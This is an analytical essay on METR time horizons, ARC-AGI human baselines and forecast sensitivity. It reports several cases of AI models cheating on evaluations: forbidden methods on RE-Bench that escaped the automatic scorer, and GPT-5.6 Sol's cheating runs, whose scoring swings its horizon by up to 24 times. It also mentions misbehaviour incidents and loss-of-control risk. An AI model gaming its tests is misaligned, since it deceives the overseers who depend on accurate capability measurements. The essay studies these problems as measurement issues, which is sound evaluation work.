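METR tried two ways of checking how much these errors matter. The simpler one was to treat every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15% and had less effect on older models. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours, so METR concluded that a few badly overestimated long tasks weren't responsible for the high figures. But the cap can't correct errors in tasks listed at under 8 hours, such as a 2-hour task listed at 6 hours.

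For the other method, SIMEX, METR added extra random errors to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon grew, and extended that trend back to zero error. This lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. When METR gave all models the same slope, the adjustment was much smaller, from 8.4 hours to 7 hours 51 minutes. Models before Opus 4.5 were hardly affected.

These corrected figures are very uncertain. When METR added about as much error as it thinks the data already contain, Opus 4.6's horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes grew by 150%. METR can't rule out a true correction anywhere between zero and 60% for leading models. The shared slope looks more attractive after this test because it produces similar results with or without the adjustment.

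### Where the model and human curves cross

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, by the analyst who found model slopes moving towards the human value, proposes a different use for the failed human attempts. METR measures the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, but people don't reach 50% on long tasks either. The success curve for METR's participants falls to 22% at 16 hours. The proposed measure is the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than those participants, which is where the two curves cross.

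With the same formula for both curves, the crossing point t* is

log t* = log h + βₚ × (log h − log hₚ) / (β − βₚ)

where h and β are the model's horizon and slope, and hₚ and βₚ are the participants'. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes on the original suite, compared with 98 minutes for people, a difference of 0.48 doublings. Its slope was 0.58 and theirs was 0.39. The formula puts the crossing about one doubling beyond GPT-5's own horizon, at roughly 4.5 hours instead of 2.3. GPT-5 was more reliable than METR's participants on tasks shorter than that. On longer tasks they did better, because their success rate fell more slowly.

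The analyst found that the crossing point had doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon had doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. At those rates, models would be as reliable as people on month-long tasks by December 2026, about four years before their 50% horizon reached a month.

Most of the gap between the 6.8-month and 1.9-month doubling times comes from the formula. If both slopes stay fixed, each doubling of a model's 50% horizon moves the crossing point by β / (β − βₚ) doublings, which is about 3 with GPT-5's slope. This alone shortens a doubling time of 6.8 months to about 2.2 months, without any extra progress.

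That sensitivity became a problem with Claude Opus 4.5. In an addendum, the analyst calculated its crossing point as 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. The formula divides by the difference between the model's slope (0.40) and the human slope (0.38), and a difference of 0.04 instead of 0.02 would have given about 16 years. The analyst warned against taking the 444 billion literally and read it as a sign that Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with METR's participants on the suite's tasks.

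A commenter suspected that the figure came from surprisingly poor results on short tasks. The addendum gives this some support, since it says that Opus 4.5's curve starts slightly lower than those of earlier models. Mistakes on short tasks flatten a curve, so a model can get an enormous crossing point partly by doing worse on easy work. The slopes also predate METR's correction of the software error that had been flattening its curves. METR's later tests suggested that most differences between models' slopes are noise, a serious weakness in a measure that divides by a difference between slopes.

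The analyst also tested what would happen if METR's participants had done better on long tasks, by raising their success rate on 16-hour tasks from 22% to 50% and leaving it unchanged on one-minute tasks.

| Human success on 16-hour tasks | Crossing point of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Crossing point of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (from METR's human curve) | 440 minutes | 444 billion minutes |
| 50% (assumed) | 39 minutes | 36 minutes |

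The result for Opus 4.5 shrinks by a factor of about 12 billion, and the ranking of the two models reverses. The 22% is also one of the least reliable numbers in METR's human data. Participants were paid for up to 8 hours per task, so they had little chance of completing a 16-hour task, and the payment scheme encouraged them to give up on hard tasks early.

The analyst replied to the commenter that better human results would change the crossing point much more than the forecast. On a curve fitted to models before Opus 4.5, AI would beat METR's participants at every task length by September 2026. Assuming 50% human success on 16-hour tasks moves the date to December 2026, and assuming 80% moves it to April 2027. But this curve goes to infinity by design. The analyst also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and said that the statistical case for this kind of curve depends heavily on which models are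 included.

The crossing point doesn't work with the human data METR has. The analyst's complaint about the 50% horizon is still reasonable, because readers often mistake 50% for a human standard. METR could instead publish success rates for people and models side by side, on tasks of similar length that both have attempted. That would answer the analyst's question for tasks of up to a few hours without extending either curve beyond the data.

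### ARC-AGI's human panels

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, compare models with members of the public instead of professionals. Each ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid.

ARC Prize kept a task for evaluation only if at least two people had solved it. It can therefore say that people solve 100% of the tasks, though a commonly quoted score for the average person is 60%. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives three other averages. People solved 62% of the test grids they attempted during the trials, which included many that ARC Prize later dropped. On the final tasks, they solved 66% of test grids, or 75% when results are grouped by task.

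The 100% figure describes what a panel can solve collectively, and it depends on the panel's size because a large panel can pass a task that most people fail. Between 2 and 10 people attempted each ARC-AGI-2 task. If each person had a 30% chance of solving a certain task, a panel of ten would include at least two solvers about 85% of the time, compared with 9% for a panel of two.

The 100% is therefore useful for showing that a task isn't broken or impossible, but it is an unfair target for a single model. A model that scores 70% is below the panel but above the average person. To compare models with the panel, an evaluator would need a panel of models and would count a task as solved if any two of them solved it.

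ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses short games with no instructions and scores a model by how many actions it needs to finish each level. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level. Only a person's first try counts, because the benchmark measures how quickly someone learns. During an earlier preview, ARC Prize excluded players on its website from the standard scores because they might have played before.

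ARC Prize also excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort, often abandoning hard ones to try more of the easy ones. Participants received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved, so skipping the hard games was a sensible way to earn more, as it was for METR's contractors. These people may therefore have understood the payment scheme, though ARC Prize thought they had misunderstood it. ARC Prize counted a session as an attempt only if it included more than 30 actions and lasted less than 30 minutes. For ARC-AGI-2, looking at a task for more than five seconds counted as an attempt.

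To score a level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a reference person needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. The choice of reference person therefore strongly affects the score. At first it was the second-best of the ten players, and The Decoder reported that ARC Prize had left out the best player as a possible outlier. ARC Prize switched to the median player on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the switch was meant to stop one unusually efficient, perhaps lucky, run from setting the standard for a level.

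But this median covers only the people who completed the level, so it also excludes failures. Suppose five of ten people complete a level, in 20, 25, 40, 60 and 100 actions, and a model needs 50.

| Reference person | Actions | Model's score on the level |
|---|---|---|
| Second-best player | 25 | 25% |
| Median of the five who finished | 40 | 64% |
| Median of all ten, with failures ranked last | At least 100 | The maximum |

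momom2, a forum commenter who worked through the scoring rule, objects that the human reference may be close to the best possible play in some games and far from it in others. If so, the same score can mean different things in different games.

The change of reference made no practical difference in April, when the best model on the official leaderboard scored 0.5%, but it matters more now. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. If that is the median used for scoring, Astra beat the typical person who finished those levels, which is harder than beating the typical person who tried them. Astra might have beaten the second-best player on fewer levels.

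Mainly to save money, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the median person's actions on a level, whereas a person can continue until the time limit. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed at that pace would earn only 4%. But the levels come in order and the later ones count for more, so a model that explores slowly at first but would play well later loses its chance at those levels.

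### What to report about the people

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, covers much of the information readers need to judge a human comparison. Under the standard, evaluators should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. They should also describe any differences between the human and AI tests. If the human score is neither an average nor the same statistic as the model's score, they should explain why.

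That last rule would help with both METR and ARC-AGI. Kwa and colleagues at METR already explain why they use only successful attempts to set task lengths. For ARC-AGI, the rule would require anyone who compares a 100% human panel score with a model's average score to justify the comparison or also give the average person's score.

Developers don't yet report such details consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on three leading models from spring 2025 against the standard. All three developers included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared in only some places, and a few were missing from every report.

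For measures based on human time, evaluators should also publish how long each unsuccessful participant worked and why they stopped. Other researchers could then recalculate the task lengths, leaving out a participant who quit from boredom after ten minutes but counting one who was still stuck after eight hours.

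## What exclusions do to trends and forecasts

Rules about which human attempts count change the task lengths used for every model. If METR found a way to count failed human attempts and this doubled every task length, every model's time horizon would double too, but the growth trend would stay the same. METR has argued since 2025 that its trend is therefore more reliable than any single score. This argument holds when an exclusion changes all models' time horizons by about the same factor, but several of the exclusions that METR tested in 2026 changed the newest models' time horizons much more than the rest.

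### Level and growth rate

METR draws its trend as a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release dates. Multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the whole line up or down without tilting it, so the doubling time doesn't change. The time until models reach some target is

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

Kwa and colleagues used this reasoning to compare errors in horizon length with errors in doubling time. Their target was a horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours, partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month. The target is 8 doublings from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, which takes 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If every horizon were half as long as measured, models would need one more doubling and reach the target 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long as estimated,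 they would reach it 4.8 years later.

A long-range forecast can still be useful when the estimated level of time horizons is badly wrong. If all horizons were ten times too long, correcting them would delay the forecast date for a one-month horizon by 3.3 doublings, or 1.9 years at 207 days per doubling.

An error in one old model's horizon has a limited effect on the trend too. In its post on the limits of time horizons, METR says it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. A line through only GPT-2 and o3, which came out six years apart, would give a doubling time of about 165 days if GPT-2's horizon is half a second and about 203 days if it is three seconds. METR's fit also uses the models in between, which reduces the difference.

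None of this helps someone who has to decide whether one particular model is dangerous. That decision depends on the level.

### METR's test of its forecast date

Kwa and colleagues also tested how much the one-month date depended on their data and methods. For each source of error, they altered the data at random 10,000 times and calculated the date from each version. They resampled the tasks, runs and models, added random errors to the human times, and tried ten combinations of settings for task weights and regularization. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide.

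Using only models from 2024 and 2025 made a bigger difference. It put half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026, though Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a trend based on seven frontier models. They also said most of their real uncertainty came from things the test left out, such as future changes in the trend and the gap between benchmark tasks and ordinary work.

The test didn't vary how cheating runs were treated, which was reasonable in 2025. Kwa and colleagues knew that models sometimes used forbidden methods on one RE-Bench task in ways the automatic scorer couldn't catch, but found that cheating didn't meaningfully affect their results. They also reported that removing RE-Bench altogether left their results largely intact. A year later, removing the published tasks, which include all of RE-Bench, cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%.

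### When newer models move more

The 2025 paper contains an example of an error that changes the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues calculated time horizons on SWE-bench Verified using estimates of how long each task would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. The estimates for the easiest group of tasks were about 4 minutes, but METR's contractors averaged 33 minutes on the four they tried. On two tasks from the one-to-four-hour group, the contractors' times roughly matched the estimates.

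Weaker models pass mostly easy tasks, so their horizons came out much too short. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks. The stronger model o1 had a horizon of 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 minutes on METR's tasks. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was about 70 days, roughly half the 143 days measured on METR's tasks for 2024 models. Kwa and colleagues think the time estimates probably explain at least part of the difference.

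An exclusion can change the measured trend if it affects some models more than others. Suppose six models come out four months apart, each with twice the horizon of the one before. If a rule halves all six horizons, the doubling time is still four months. If it multiplies only the newest model's horizon by 24, the best-fitting line has a doubling time of 2.4 months. In a longer series of 13 models over four years, the same change to the newest model gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, because the fit includes more unchanged models.

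Multiplying a scoring gap, measured in doublings, by the doubling time also converts it into months of progress. The table does this for some of the choices METR has tested, using two doubling times. Four months is close to METR's figure for models since 2023, and 207 days is the 2025 paper's figure for the whole period.

| Choice | Change in 50% horizon | Doublings | At 4 months each | At 207 days each |
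|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the regularization error, recent models | Up to −20% | 0.3 | 1.3 months | 2.2 months |
| Passing instead of failing cheating runs, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | +38% | 0.5 | 1.9 months | 3.2 months |
| Removing published tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | −40% | 0.7 | 3 months | 5 months |
| Discarding instead of failing cheating runs, GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 times longer | 2.7 | 11 months | 1.5 years |
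| Passing instead of failing cheating runs, GPT-5.6 Sol | At least 24 times longer | 4.6 | 18 months | 2.6 years |

These conversions calculate a lead in time from a gap in scores and an assumed growth rate. Sol's gap converts to 18 months, or to 2.6 years if you assume slower growth, so the 18-month lead is not a METR finding.

For Sol, the treatment of cheating runs determines whether the one-month forecast has already come true. If cheating counts as failure, Sol is 3.9 doublings short of 167 hours, or about 16 months away at four months per doubling. If the cheating runs are discarded, it is about five months away. If cheating counts as success, Sol passed 167 hours in June 2026, three years ahead of METR's central estimate.

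### Which models the trend includes

Leaving a model out of the trend is also an exclusion, and choosing a start date leaves out many models at once. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three start dates. The last column applies the newer figures to Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes.

| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Time for Opus 4.5's horizon to grow to 167 hours |
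|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 2.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 1.8 years |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1.2 years |

Changing the start date moves the forecast by a year and a half, more than most exclusions of runs or tasks do. The two figures in the top row agree partly because METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite and reused their old horizons. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed a different scaffold, and some had been too weak at release to affect the trend.

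There is some evidence that growth sped up. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), and that it stayed above the trend when they used fractional scores. But choosing a start date after looking at the chart can make a run of good results look like a new trend. METR gives no confidence interval for the since-2024 figures, and Kwa and colleagues recommended a formal test for a change in growth rate.

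METR's post on limits adds a concern from METR researcher Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging how much growth accelerated in 2025. Most of the long tasks have no measured human times, and METR's estimates for them may be consistently too high or too low. The post argues that such an error would hardly affect the long-run trend, since the tasks' lengths span a factor of about 10,000.

Later data support METR on the long-run trend. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* lists doubling times from METR's results file of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, using data up to April 2026. These are close to the January figures, although METR had since corrected the regularization error and added several models.

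METR doesn't measure every important release. Its results page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR says it has limited capacity and prioritises evaluations that inform judgements about the risks of autonomous AI. It publishes a horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it "can stand behind".

That is a sensible condition for publishing a score, but it can bias a trend. The hardest models to estimate are those that cheat a lot and those that pass the longest tasks, and the models that pass the longest tasks are the strongest. Statisticians would call their scores "missing not at random". If strong models drop out for this reason, the remaining points will make growth look slower than it is.

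How runs are scored can also decide which models are included in a trend. Poleg's chart follows the running record, so a model affects the line only if it beats all earlier ones. Sol would set a record if its cheating runs were discarded or counted as successes, but if they count as failures, it falls just short of Opus 4.6's 12 hours and would be left out.

Trends can also omit unreleased models. From August to October 2026, METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's main conclusion, published on 5 November, was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate came from an index of benchmark scores, not from time horizons.

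On that index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7, and METR attributed its own higher figure to the inclusion of unreleased models. The commentator thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The internal models make that conclusion much harder to defend. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later period look fast by comparison.

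### The 16-hour limit

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes Mythos as having reached the upper edge of METR's range.

Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. That is far too few to measure a long horizon well, because METR needs many tasks that the model fails about half the time. If the fit used only those five tasks, with a slope of 0.6, and the model either always passed or always failed each one, passing three instead of two would make the horizon 2.6 times longer. At four months per doubling, that is more than five months of progress. Including the rest of the suite makes the estimate more stable, but it does so by extrapolating from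 shorter tasks.

Lee said in April that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact, because Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

If an evaluator plots every model beyond the 16-hour limit at 16 hours, growth will seem to stop there. Leaving those models out makes the trend depend on older ones. It is better to enter each as "at least 16 hours", as survival analysis does with a person who is still working when time runs out. The forecast then becomes less precise, which is appropriate because the data don't show how far beyond the limit the models are.

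### Forecasts about work the suite leaves out

METR's suite contains little messy work, which affects a forecast only if models improve at such work at a different rate than at tidier work. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of that in 2025. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and tidier halves. Leaving out messy tasks would have raised the scores without changing the trend much.

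In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this no longer holds, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts, and it also fell behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress.

Naam's data describe real work, but they cover only four months, and staff choose which jobs to give an AI system. If they hand over harder jobs as models improve, the success rate at each task length may hardly rise. Kwa and colleagues gave every model the same tasks, which avoids that problem, but none of those tasks was very messy.

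Assumptions about future growth can matter more than any of these exclusions. The group behind *AI 2027* uses a forecasting model that, like the crossing-point forecast, allows horizons to grow faster than exponentially. One number in the model sets how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes. According to METR's post on limits, changing that number moves the forecast date for an AI system the group calls an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

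### Where METR's measurements stand

On 2 September 2026, Mythos Preview was still the latest model on METR's results page. METR had not added GPT-5.6 Sol, and its standard method in the Sol evaluation was still to count cheating as failure. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out later that month.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Their methods include new work on estimating task difficulty, diagnostics for time horizons, and a modelling method called MCI. When METR changes its tasks, it can't simply add the new results to the old trend line. In January, METR changed its tasks and evaluation software and used a slightly different set of models, which shortened the estimated doubling time of time horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

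METR has also tried a measure that doesn't depend on passes and failures. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Evaluators still have to decide which results count. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress until METR checked their gains and found only random noise.

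The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, can be used to compare the newest models. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Jaeho Lee, gives Astra 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and Sol 162. The index isn't tied to METR's 16-hour limit, but its scores depend on which benchmarks go into it. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164.

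### Judging risk without a robust horizon

When METR had no robust horizon for Sol, it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. It also had access to the model's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI told it about incidents of misbehaviour inside the company. METR focused more on what the model could do than on whether it would misbehave, because it thinks limited ability is still what mainly prevents a catastrophic loss of control. It expects a model's intentions to matter more as abilities grow.

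METR went further in its investigation at Anthropic, examining data on training and computing power and interviewing staff. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, because they had answered with little thought and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain.

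Such estimates can directly inform safety decisions. In a comment that thezvi quotes, METR's Ajeya Cotra said that, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

Outsiders can't check this evidence as they can check a time horizon, where a critic can use METR's public run data to drop a task family and refit the curve in an afternoon. Infobae reports that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential details that could speed up other developers. Readers of the Anthropic report therefore have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.
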